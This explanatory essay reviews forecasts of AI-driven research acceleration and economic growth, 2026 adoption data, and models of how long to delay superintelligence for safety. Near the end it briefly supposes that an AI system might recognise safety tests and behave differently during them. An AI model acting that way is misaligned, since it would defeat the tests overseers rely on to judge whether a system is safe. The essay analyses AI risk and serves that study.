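Efficiency had the lower ratio in 80 per cent of the draws. An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. AI companies could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing how much less compute they need each year to do the same work. Cunningham and colleagues also want them to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. They found no public data on spending on running AI researchers.

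### Can more researchers make up for too little compute?

By one estimate, experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. A company that suddenly had millions of AI researchers might not have enough chips to test their ideas.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the price of compute relative to researchers to estimate how easily one can replace the other. When they counted all research compute, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so extra researchers could largely make up for a lack of chips. When they counted experiments close to the size of the largest models, it was −0.10, which is effectively zero. In that case, more of either is no use without more of the other.

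The two results have opposite implications, and they depend on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Better algorithms don't necessarily solve the problem, because they reduce the compute each experiment needs but also allow a better final model. If experiments have to improve along with that model, a company with a fixed number of chips can never run more of them.

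To study AI progress from 2012 to 2023, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older models with and without particular inventions. Tadepalli reports that they could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency. A factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more at larger scale, and only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. Companies already have enough compute to benefit from changes that depend on scale, so they could discover more of them without adding chips. But small experiments might not reveal which ones are worth having.

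On the other side, researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones. In some situations, AI can also predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work, and a company that chose its experiments better would need fewer of them. If compute is nevertheless an essential input, it should count as part of research effort when estimating r. One such adjustment raises the growth of research effort in Tadepalli's calculation from 0.86 to 1.15, which lowers the efficiency ratio from 1.07 to 0.8.

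### Data, judgment and waiting

Data may be less of an obstacle to AI research than to other work. The supply of text on the internet will probably grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. But AI systems can learn mathematics and programming by trying problems and checking the answers. Much of AI research is similar, because a programmer can quickly test whether a change makes training faster, whereas a test in biology may take months.

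AI could therefore get rapidly better at improving algorithms without getting much better at most other valuable work, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "narrow" acceleration. METR's results are compatible with this, since they come mostly from tasks with clear answers.

The Decoder reported that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic after AI began writing most of the code. Choosing which questions to study and judging whether a result is any good may be harder to hand over to AI than code review. The failed projects in Kirgis's study are consistent with this, but two cases with an older model aren't enough to establish it.

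If AI improves only some parts of AI research, progress may speed up briefly rather than keep accelerating. Suppose the code that runs a model's calculations already uses half of a chip's capacity. Even a perfect programmer could only double its speed, and further gains would have to come from elsewhere. A July 2026 study by Tom Davidson and colleagues found that automation could in principle overcome such bottlenecks if it spread quickly enough through both software and hardware research. No one has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

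METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some of the best evidence available because METR could examine Anthropic's operations directly, but according to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks.

Finally, training a leading model can take three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't by itself shorten that time. This limits how soon an improved AI system can help build the next one, and Ord thinks this generation time determines how far acceleration can go. Companies can partly avoid the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by overlapping their training runs. Anthropic finished its three latest internal models in July, in August or September, and in September or October, so it had a better research assistant every month or two. But each model had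 less time to contribute to the next than those dates suggest, because work on its successor had probably begun before it was finished.

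## Would faster AI progress speed up science and the economy?

Faster AI progress would probably speed up science and the economy, but they would speed up much less than AI does unless AI also took over most of the slow steps in research and production. An AI model can double its score on a test without shortening a drug trial or getting a house built. Those effects require someone to use the model to design something, and other people to build, approve, buy and learn to use the result. People who expect explosive growth think AGI could do most of this work itself. Sceptics think a few slow steps will hold back the rest, and that greater intelligence won't help much with some of them.

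### Three eras of growth

Robin Hanson bases his case for a new era on past accelerations in growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he divides human history into three eras and argues that the economy doubled at fairly regular intervals within each. He uses population as a proxy for output in the earlier eras, because most people lived near subsistence and extra output mainly fed extra people.

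| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed compared with the era before | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | About 900 years | 250 times faster | 7 |
| Industry | About 15 years | 60 times faster | 10 |

If another jump multiplied the growth rate by 60 to 250, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson gives a week to a month, which is shorter than his own factors imply. He also suggests that a jump may be due, since the industrial era has had about as many doublings as the eras before it.

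Estimates of the next jump in economic growth depend heavily on which model is fitted to past growth. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, tried two models that matched the data almost equally well. One adds the growth of each era together and gives a doubling time in the next era of anywhere from about three weeks to four years. The other lets one era blend into the next and gives one to two and a half weeks. Hanson preferred the blended model, but it implied that the industrial economy was still speeding up towards a doubling every six years, or growth of about 12 per cent a year. World growth has shown no sign of rising to that rate since. In a December 2000 version of the paper, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster era within a century.

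He also makes a separate economic argument that machines could cause such a jump. Farming, mining, energy and construction each make up a small part of a rich economy, so even a huge improvement in one of them wouldn't change the overall growth rate much. Labour matters more because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he points out that factories can already double the stock of machines within weeks or months, but extra machines are of little use without extra workers, and people take about twenty years to raise and train. If factories could also make the workers, the economy might double every month or so, even if those workers were no more capable than people.

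In Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson similarly found that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth (which he defines as more than 30 per cent a year) if machines can replace labour very effectively.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that a small change in assumptions would change this result. In the simplest version, output depends on the stock of machines raised to some power. As with r in software research, the growth rate stays steady only if this power is exactly 1. It falls over time if the power is lower and keeps rising if it is higher. This is a good objection to forecasts of endless growth, but it doesn't rule out a long burst of fast growth. With a power of 0.95, the economy would still be growing at about 70 per cent of its initial rate after the stock of machines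 had risen a thousandfold.

### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) offers an explanation for the pattern in Hanson's eras that needs only two assumptions. The first is that every person has the same small chance of inventing something everyone can use, so twice as many people make technology improve twice as fast. The second is that, for most of history, better technology allowed more people to survive instead of making each person richer. More people therefore produce more ideas, which in turn support more people, so the population's growth rate should rise in proportion to its size.

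| Year | World population | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% |
| 1960 | 3 billion | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% |

Between 1500 and 1960, population rose about sevenfold and its growth rate about eightfold, which is close to what the model predicts.

Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the ice age ended, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. Larger regions could support more people, so they should have developed faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed in order of land area by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. The Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone tools, and everyone on Flinders Island, the smallest region, had died out.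 If size made no difference, the chance of this order would be 1 in 120. But the calculation treats every order as equally likely, and the regions also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could farm.

*1960* (2019) explains that the loop broke down in the twentieth century because people began to have fewer children than their resources would have allowed, so more wealth no longer meant more inventors. AGI could restore the loop, because a company that earned more could buy more chips and run more AI researchers without waiting for children to grow up. This is the same feedback as in the model of software research, applied to technology in general.

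### How good is the ancient data?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel calls most of the data from before modern times "extremely unreliable" and reports that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to a single source. Scholars have often estimated prehistoric populations by multiplying the inhabited area by the population density of modern foraging peoples. Under this method, the estimate rises whenever people settle a new continent, whether or not their technology has improved.

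Kremer got similar results when he tested his model on three other sets of estimates, but this is only mildly reassuring because their compilers relied on the same limited evidence. A better defence is that ancient population growth must have been tiny. If the population had grown by even 0.1 per cent a year since 10,000 BC, 4 million people would have become more than 600 billion by now. So growth has certainly sped up over the long run, but nobody knows whether it did so smoothly. Garfinkel concludes that a single change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

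Hanson's argument has the same data problem, and it generalises from only two jumps. In *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, Holden Karnofsky treats it as undisputed that the modern phase is far shorter and faster than the earlier ones, but he leaves open whether that came from continuous acceleration or a new kind of growth. Either way, the economy has shifted to a much higher growth rate at least once, so another shift is possible. But two past jumps, one of them known mainly from guesses about prehistoric populations, are too little evidence to predict when another might happen or how large it would be.

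### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, rely on recent trends in AI instead. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a hundred years of technological progress within ten. To illustrate this, they imagine the inventions of 1925 to 2025 arriving in the decade after 1925. Scientists would discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours.

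Their estimate begins with the number of AI researchers the world could run. The cost of running a model at a given level of ability has been falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would increase the number of AI researchers 25-fold each year, while human research effort grows by only about 4 per cent.

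MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing about 600 times faster than human research effort, because 2,400 per cent a year is 600 times 4 per cent. That exaggerates the difference, because AI effort would double about every two and a half months and human effort every 18 years, which makes AI about 80 times faster. This is still a very large gap, and it would quickly matter once AI could do a researcher's job. In their illustration, AI starts out equal to 100,000 expert researchers, compared with about 10 million human researchers worldwide. If AI effort grew 25-fold a year, it would catch up in about 17 months.

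They then ask how much total research effort would have to grow to fit a century of progress into a decade, allowing for ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating each other's work.

| | Growth in research effort over ten years |
|---|---|
| Needed for a century of progress | 600-fold |
| Needed with an allowance for physical experiments | 10,000-fold |
| Their conservative forecast after AI matches human researchers | 10 million-fold |
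| Their aggressive forecast | 100 trillion-fold |

The conservative forecast assumes that AI training runs stop getting bigger and that AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. It still leaves a thousandfold margin, so the growth rates could be much lower than estimated without changing the conclusion.

The allowance for physical experiments is much easier to dispute, because it assumes that ten times as much thinking can make up for the time and equipment that experiments need. This may be about right in some fields, since AI researchers could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and design the rest extremely well. But no amount of thinking can show what a drug does to patients after five years if nobody has taken it for that long.

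MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field doesn't limit it. Even if medicine and particle physics stood still, they argue, mathematics, computer science and computational biology might advance far enough to make up the difference. Whether this reply works depends on what we want to measure, since three centuries of progress in mathematics might raise the average to one century without curing cancer.

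### Factories that build factories

Better technology could also speed up production. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to improve robots until they can do nearly all skilled manual work. Robots could then mine materials, build factories and make more robots, so human labour would no longer limit the size of industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an industrial explosion.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare robots to solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while total capacity has risen more than 100,000-fold. On average, the price fell by about 27 per cent each time capacity doubled. If robots followed a similar path, they would get cheaper as more were built. Judging from how quickly factories can already produce robots and other factories, MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial output could double every few years or even every few months.

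Energy and materials would allow several such doublings. Humanity uses about 0.01 per cent as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight. Collecting the sunlight that falls on less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts would provide a hundred times today's energy supply. A hundredfold increase is between six and seven doublings, so if output and energy use both doubled every year, industry would reach that limit in under seven years.

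They expect the early stages of an industrial explosion to be fairly gradual, because people would have to build the first capable robots. General-purpose robots were still so clumsy in 2025 that MacAskill and Moorhouse compared them to an extremely drunk person. The explosion would therefore probably begin some time after AI had sped up research that needs only computers.

### Why the slow parts matter

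Arjun Ramani, a journalist at The Economist, and Zhengdong Wang, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2023 essay in The Gradient that transformative AI is very hard to achieve. They start from the observation that trend growth in output per person in the leading economy has not exceeded three per cent a year. Steam engines, electricity, modern medicine, computers and the internet all changed how people live, but none pushed growth above that rate. Ramani and Wang therefore want strong evidence before they believe that AI will be different. That is reasonable, although someone who applied the same rule in 1700 would have expected growth to stay close to zero and failed to predict the Industrial Revolution.

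Their main explanation comes from the economist William Baumol, who noticed in the 1960s that slow sectors can hold back a whole economy. For example, an economy might split its labour equally between writing essays and constructing buildings, and its people might always want the two in the same proportion. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster, most of the writers can become builders. But the economy only about doubles, because construction is no quicker and now takes up nearly all the work. Ramani and Wang cite research on American history which found that uneven innovation of this kind has slowed overall productivity growth.

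Research can have the same problem. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can make 90 days of the work a hundred times faster but can't speed up the other 10. The project now takes 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 days, which is about nine times faster. Speeding up AI's part a thousand times instead of a hundred would hardly help, because the other work takes up 92 per cent of the remaining time. If AI could instead halve those 10 days, the project would be about 17 times faster than it was originally.

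The table repeats the calculation for other shares of unchanged work. The last column shows the time needed for research that would otherwise have taken a century.

| Share of the work that AI can't speed up | Speed-up if the rest is 100 times faster | Time for a century of research |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 50 years |
| 30% | 3.3 times | 31 years |
| 10% | 9.2 times | 11 years |
| 1% | 50 times | 2 years |

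With 10 per cent of the work unchanged, the result is very close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's century in a decade. They could therefore agree with Ramani and Wang that bottlenecks exist and still disagree about the outcome, because it depends mainly on how much of the work stays slow. That share surely differs between fields, and nobody has measured it well for a world with AGI. Laboratories could also run far more of these 10.9-day projects at once, if they had enough equipment and people for the slow part.

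Ramani and Wang quote the economist Matt Clancy as saying that without complete automation "we get no acceleration at all". He means that research would not keep getting faster, though it could still speed up ninefold once.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Some slow steps need knowledge that AI can't get from books. Ramani and Wang give the example of cooking, where a detailed recipe and a good kitchen are not enough for someone who has never cooked. They say experts in their own jobs often know answers they have never recorded. An AI system might have to learn this kind of knowledge on the job, and companies may be reluctant to let it practise on high-stakes work.

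This would slow AI down at first, but perhaps not for long. Once one AI system had learned to run a particular kind of laboratory, its owner could copy it to every similar laboratory, whereas each human technician has to learn separately. Current systems are poor at this kind of learning, but AGI would need it to match capable humans.

Other steps are slow because of rules and politics. London pays its Underground drivers nearly twice the national median wage, although the technology to replace at least part of their work has existed for decades. Housing, energy, transport and health care make up over a third of American output, and regulation and complicated physical work slow down all of them. AI could make some of these delays worse. For example, an opponent of a new building could use AI to write a 1,000-page objection in five minutes that somebody would then have to answer.

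People may also prefer that humans do some kinds of work, even when machines do it better. Computers have played chess better than humans for decades, yet audiences still watch human players. Ramani and Wang expect people to pay more for human teachers, artists and carers as everything else gets cheaper, which would hold down measured growth. Their prediction is plausible, but it matters more for forecasts of national income than for risk. A government could develop new weapons very quickly while most of its citizens still paid for human teachers and nurses.

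The essay's economics has held up better than its examples of technical failure. It quotes a 2023 judgment that AI drivers had comprehensively failed despite massive effort. That is no longer true of Waymo's driverless taxis.

### AI as normal technology

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that change will be slow. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because institutions determine how quickly people adopt a technology. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, illustrates their three stages with an example from law. Developing a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the progress in generative AI so far has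 been invention. Faster AI progress would therefore directly speed up only invention.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that a gradual start doesn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies, because its effects may arrive slowly at first and then much faster. That logic is right, but Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the delay occurs because organisations take a long time to change. An answer to them would have to explain how AI would get around slow-changing organisations.

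AGI might speed up adoption in two ways. It could carry out much of the reorganisation itself, including rewriting software, training staff and checking that the new process worked. New companies built around AI could also take customers from old ones that refused to change. Neither would help much where the law requires a human signature, as it often does in medicine. AI research has fewer such rules, and the companies that develop AI are also its keenest users, so slow adoption is a much weaker obstacle there.

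### What the 2026 figures show

AI has spread unusually quickly among individuals. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that it took about four decades for 70 per cent of American households to get electricity and about six for telephones, although newer technologies have generally spread faster. Generative AI reached nearly 53 per cent of the population within three years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, faster than the personal computer or the internet. The comparison with electricity and telephones is not like-for-like, because each house first had to be wired for them.

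Many people who use generative AI don't use it much. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62 per cent of people surveyed in May 2026 used generative AI, but only about a quarter of those users, or about 15 per cent of everyone surveyed, used it every day.

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18 per cent of firms in a nationally representative US Census Bureau survey were using AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Firms expected the figure to reach 22 per cent within six months. Stanford HAI reports that 88 per cent of surveyed organisations were using AI in 2025. Firm size probably explains much of the gap. Most American firms are very small, and the share in the Census survey rises to 32 per cent when larger employers are given more weight.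 Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, it is 50 to 60 per cent.

In the Census survey, 57 per cent of firms that had adopted AI used it in no more than three business functions, such as sales. Stanford HAI describes the use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, as still at an early stage. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well, because a company can buy a tool much faster than it can reorganise around it.

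Software development shows how a large rise in output can lead to a much smaller rise in results. Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains in their own productivity than METR found in the company's overall progress, and human code review had become a bottleneck, as Ramani and Wang would have predicted. But even the doubling that METR estimated is far more than most technologies have done for a company, and people were still involved in most of the work.

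AI's effect on the wider economy is still modest. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it, or a little over 0.5 per cent of national output. That value had grown by 54 per cent in a year, and at that rate it would be ten times as large in a little over five years. Official productivity figures miss most of this value because they are based on sales and many of the tools are free. They can also understate the benefit of a new technology early on, when firms spend time and money learning to use it.

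### Why this can't settle what AGI would do

Both sides would have expected figures like these. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast begins when AI can do nearly all the thinking that research requires, which present systems can't do. Until then, people have to do whatever AI can't, so the bottleneck argument implies a modest effect on the economy. The effect could become much larger once AI can do most of that remaining work.

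Rapid adoption is equally weak evidence for an explosion. People can adopt a tool quickly because it is cheap and easy to try, even if it never replaces them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against changing one's view of AI's future because of a single product. They were writing about people who came to agree with them after GPT-5 disappointed, but the warning also applies to people impressed by a later model.

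Better evidence would come from whether the slow steps speed up. If AI began to shorten the time from a promising molecule to an approved drug, or robots began to do most of the work of building robot factories, Ramani and Wang's case would be much weaker. If AI could do nearly everything a researcher does at a desk and those steps still hardly sped up, MacAskill and Moorhouse would have to explain why.

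National growth figures would probably be among the last indicators to change. Suppose a fully automated sector made up 0.1 per cent of the economy and doubled in size every year. It would add about 0.1 percentage points to growth in its first year and less than one point in its fourth, which would be easy to mistake for an ordinary good year. In its seventh year it would add about six points, and no leading economy has ever sustained even half that rate of growth.

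## How long is it worth waiting to make advanced AI safer?

It may be worth waiting decades if the aim is to prevent human extinction, but often only a few years or less if the aim is to give people alive today the longest possible lives. On one set of illustrative numbers, the best wait is about 38 years for preventing extinction and about nine years for lengthening lives. Either way, waiting helps only if AI gets safer in the meantime, and nobody has measured how quickly it does.

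### Does difficulty buy time?

If AGI is hard to build, people get time to prepare without having to agree on a delay. Suppose launching AGI today would carry a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. After 20 years the risk would be about 6 per cent. Preparation matters most if the world changes quickly after AGI, because there would be little time to correct mistakes.

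But early research may be about the wrong kind of system. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that many experiments in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, need an actual model. Researchers who choose the wrong design may learn little about the one AGI ends up using. If the first ten of those 20 years were wasted this way, the risk would still be about 17 per cent. Research is most likely to be wasted if AGI depends on a rare insight, because nobody can study a method before somebody has thought of it. If AGI comes from steady improvements to language models, today's safety research is more likely to remain useful.

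Hardware also gets cheaper during a long wait, which adds to the overhang. McAleese worries that more groups could then afford to build superintelligence, including small teams with no safety staff. They would be harder for regulators to find and harder to bring into an agreement.

### State risk and transition risk

Waiting also carries risk because AI is not the only danger. State risk builds up for as long as a situation lasts, like the risk of nuclear war while countries keep nuclear weapons. Transition risk comes once, from moving between one situation and another. Creating the first superintelligence is a transition that could cause a catastrophe, but a superintelligence with good goals could then protect people from most other dangers. A delay therefore gives people time to reduce the transition risk but exposes them to more state risk.

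McAleese compared the two using estimates from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and natural disasters together carry an existential risk of about 0.3 per cent a century, or 0.003 percentage points a year. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by one percentage point. On these figures, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. A thousand years of state risk at this level would add up to only about 3 per cent.

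New technologies are a bigger concern. Ord's estimates of the risk this century from engineered pandemics and other dangers that people may create, including unforeseen ones, add up to about 8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for AI. Some people therefore want to build superintelligence first, because it might help humanity get through the arrival of the other technologies safely. If it came last, people would have to survive all the others without its help and then face the risk from AI as well.

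McAleese replies that hurrying would leave less time for alignment research, which could cancel the benefit. His own figures support this, since a risk of 8 per cent a century averages about 0.08 points a year, roughly a twelfth of the one point he expects a year of research to remove. But the one-point figure is a guess, and if safety research slowed to less than a twelfth of that pace, waiting would do more harm than good. He would prefer to slow other dangerous technologies too and speed up protective ones, so that delaying AI didn't leave people more exposed.

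### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with a seemingly overwhelming argument for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second that settling the supercluster is delayed.

Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. If the future would otherwise last a billion years, each percentage point of extinction risk means an average loss of ten million years. He therefore held that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

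The ten million years measure how bad extinction would be, not how long it would be sensible to wait. With a background extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have about one chance in 22,000 of surviving even 10,000 years. The argument depends on the view that creating additional happy people is good. Someone who holds a person-affecting view, on which morality is about the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway, can reject that premise. Bostrom acknowledged in the same paper that such a person would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people alive today would die of old age before the benefits arrived.

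### When a 97 per cent risk is acceptable

Bostrom (2026) did that weighing 23 years later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers only people now alive and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and never building it would mean losing a chance to prevent some of those deaths.

His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, he assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. With it, medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the risk that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

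(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. At that risk, a person has a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years, which averages out to about the 40 years they would have had anyway.

This result comes almost entirely from the assumption about medicine. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33 per cent. It would rise to 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

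### How the best date depends on safety research

A patient whose only choice is surgery now or never might accept terrible odds, but if the surgeon is improving, waiting could be better. In Bostrom's next model, the risk from AI therefore falls by a fixed percentage each year while people keep dying at today's rate. The table shows how long people should wait to maximise their expected years of life.

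| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

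The 31 years is a correction to Bostrom's published table, which lists 14.3 years there, the same as for a starting risk of 80 per cent. His formula gives 31.4.

The best wait is short when safety research is very fast, because it soon removes most of the risk. It is also short when the research is very slow, because people die during the delay while the risk barely falls. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, the best policy is to launch as soon as the risk is below about 69 per cent. Slower progress on safety can therefore justify launching a more dangerous system, which many people would find hard to accept.

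Bostrom also tried other assumptions about what people value. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, discounting future years of life by 3 per cent annually lengthens the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait drops to 6.7 years. He concludes that such changes don't overturn the basic result, which is fair in this case but not when safety research is slow. If the same starting risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, discounting alone changes the best policy from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

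### One example under two moral views

The same numbers can also show how much the ideal wait depends on whether we prioritise existing people or the survival of humanity. Suppose again, for illustration, that the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year.

If we count only people alive today, waiting a year at the start is clearly worth it. The wait lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points. About 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and half of them would have benefited from an immediate launch, so the loss is about 1.25 points. As the risk falls, each further year lowers it by less, while the loss grows because a launch would be more likely to succeed. After about nine years, the yearly gain and loss are equal.

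For the exact answer, let *p* be the risk now and *s* the rate at which it falls, which is −ln(0.9), or 0.105, for a fall of 10 per cent a year. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). In Bostrom's model, a person's expected remaining years of life if the launch happens at time *t* are

E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*e^(−*st*)) / *m*₁

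The first part is the years lived while waiting. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. E(*t*) is highest when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *s*) = 0.0243 / 0.1304 = 18.6 per cent

A risk of 50 per cent takes 9.4 years to fall that far, which matches the entry in Bostrom's table. The starting risk affects how long people should wait but not the risk they should accept at the end.

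Now suppose the only aim is to avoid extinction, and that other dangers carry an extinction risk *h* of 0.1 per cent a year. That is slightly more than the 8 per cent a century that McAleese took from Ord. The chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is

e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*e^(−*st*))

Bostrom cites a 2021 model with this structure. Waiting remains worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of a safe launch, in proportion, by more than the yearly background risk. The two are equal when the risk from AI has fallen to

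*h* / (*h* + *s*) = 0.001 / 0.1064 = 0.9 per cent

That takes about 38 years. The table compares the two dates with launching immediately and with a compromise at 20 years.

| | Launch now | After 9.4 years | After 20 years | After 38 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe at launch | 50% | 19% | 6% | 1% |
| Chance that humanity survives | 50% | 81% | 92% | 95% |
| Chance that a person alive today lives to see a successful launch | 50% | 64% | 57% | 39% |
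| That person's expected remaining years | 700 | 910 | 813 | 565 |

Compared with launching after 9.4 years, the compromise reduces existing people's expected years of life by about a tenth, but it lowers the chance of extinction from 19 to 8 per cent. So even someone who cares mainly about existing people, but gives some weight to humanity's survival, might prefer to wait well beyond nine years.

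The extinction result is sensitive to the background risk. If that risk were 1 per cent a year, perhaps because weaker AI had made biological weapons easier to build, the best wait would be about 17 years. At McAleese's figure for state risk alone, the best wait would be about 71 years.

The result for existing people depends more on how much superintelligence can improve medicine. If it adds only 20 years to the average life, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to about 19.5, and the acceptable risk falls to about 6 per cent. A lag between the launch and the new treatments makes much less difference. Clinical trials might well take ten years, but that delay would be the same whenever the launch took place.

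### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

So far the risk has fallen at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks safety research would speed up once AGI existed, because researchers could study the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. The easiest problems would go first, and progress would then slow down. In his more detailed model, the risk falls like this once AGI is available:

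| Time since AGI became available | Assumed yearly fall in the remaining risk |
|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% |
| Next year | 25% |
| Next five years | 5% or 10% |
| After that | 2% |

Suppose that AGI is five years away and that the risk, now 50 per cent, falls by 10 per cent a year until then. The risk would be about 30 per cent when AGI arrived. Under this model the best pause lasts 1.3 years, by which time the risk would be about 15 per cent.

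If people could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, the best launch date in the same scenario would be about four years from now, including the pause. That is nearly a year before AGI would otherwise have arrived. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

We can learn little from the exact length of the pause, because it depends closely on the assumed speeds of progress. Many of the best pauses in Bostrom's results last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumes progress slows. Nobody could have data on these timings yet. His general point is more convincing, that a month of delay is probably worth more once the system is finished than earlier on, because researchers can learn things from it that they can't learn from its predecessors.

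That is a good reason to pause after AGI, but a weaker reason to hurry towards it. Hurrying makes sense in Bostrom's model because people are dying in the meantime. Someone trying to prevent extinction could both prepare slowly before AGI and pause after it, and would give up the slow preparation only if it made the pause harder to achieve.

Bostrom adds that launching when test results are good enough is better than launching on a fixed date. In one version of his model, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, they shorten the pause because some systems turn out to be safer than people feared. The tests in the model are crude, since a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe passes each one 80 per cent of the time. Real tests might be even less reliable if a system could recognise them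 and behave differently.

### Who agreed to the surgery?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to nearly everything about this approach. He complains that Bostrom counts only people alive today, even though Bostrom has worked for years on the importance of future generations. He also thinks Bostrom leaves out most of what existing people want. Many care about their descendants or humanity's future, and Häggström expects the average person would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

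Bostrom discusses people's concern for their relatives but argues that its effects roughly cancel out, since a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers. This is reasonable for relatives who are both alive, but it doesn't cover a wish that humanity should continue. If existing people have that wish, even a theory that counts only their interests should include it. It's unclear how strong this wish is. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader argued that people's spending and falling birth rates suggest it is weak, and another replied that governments already plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead.

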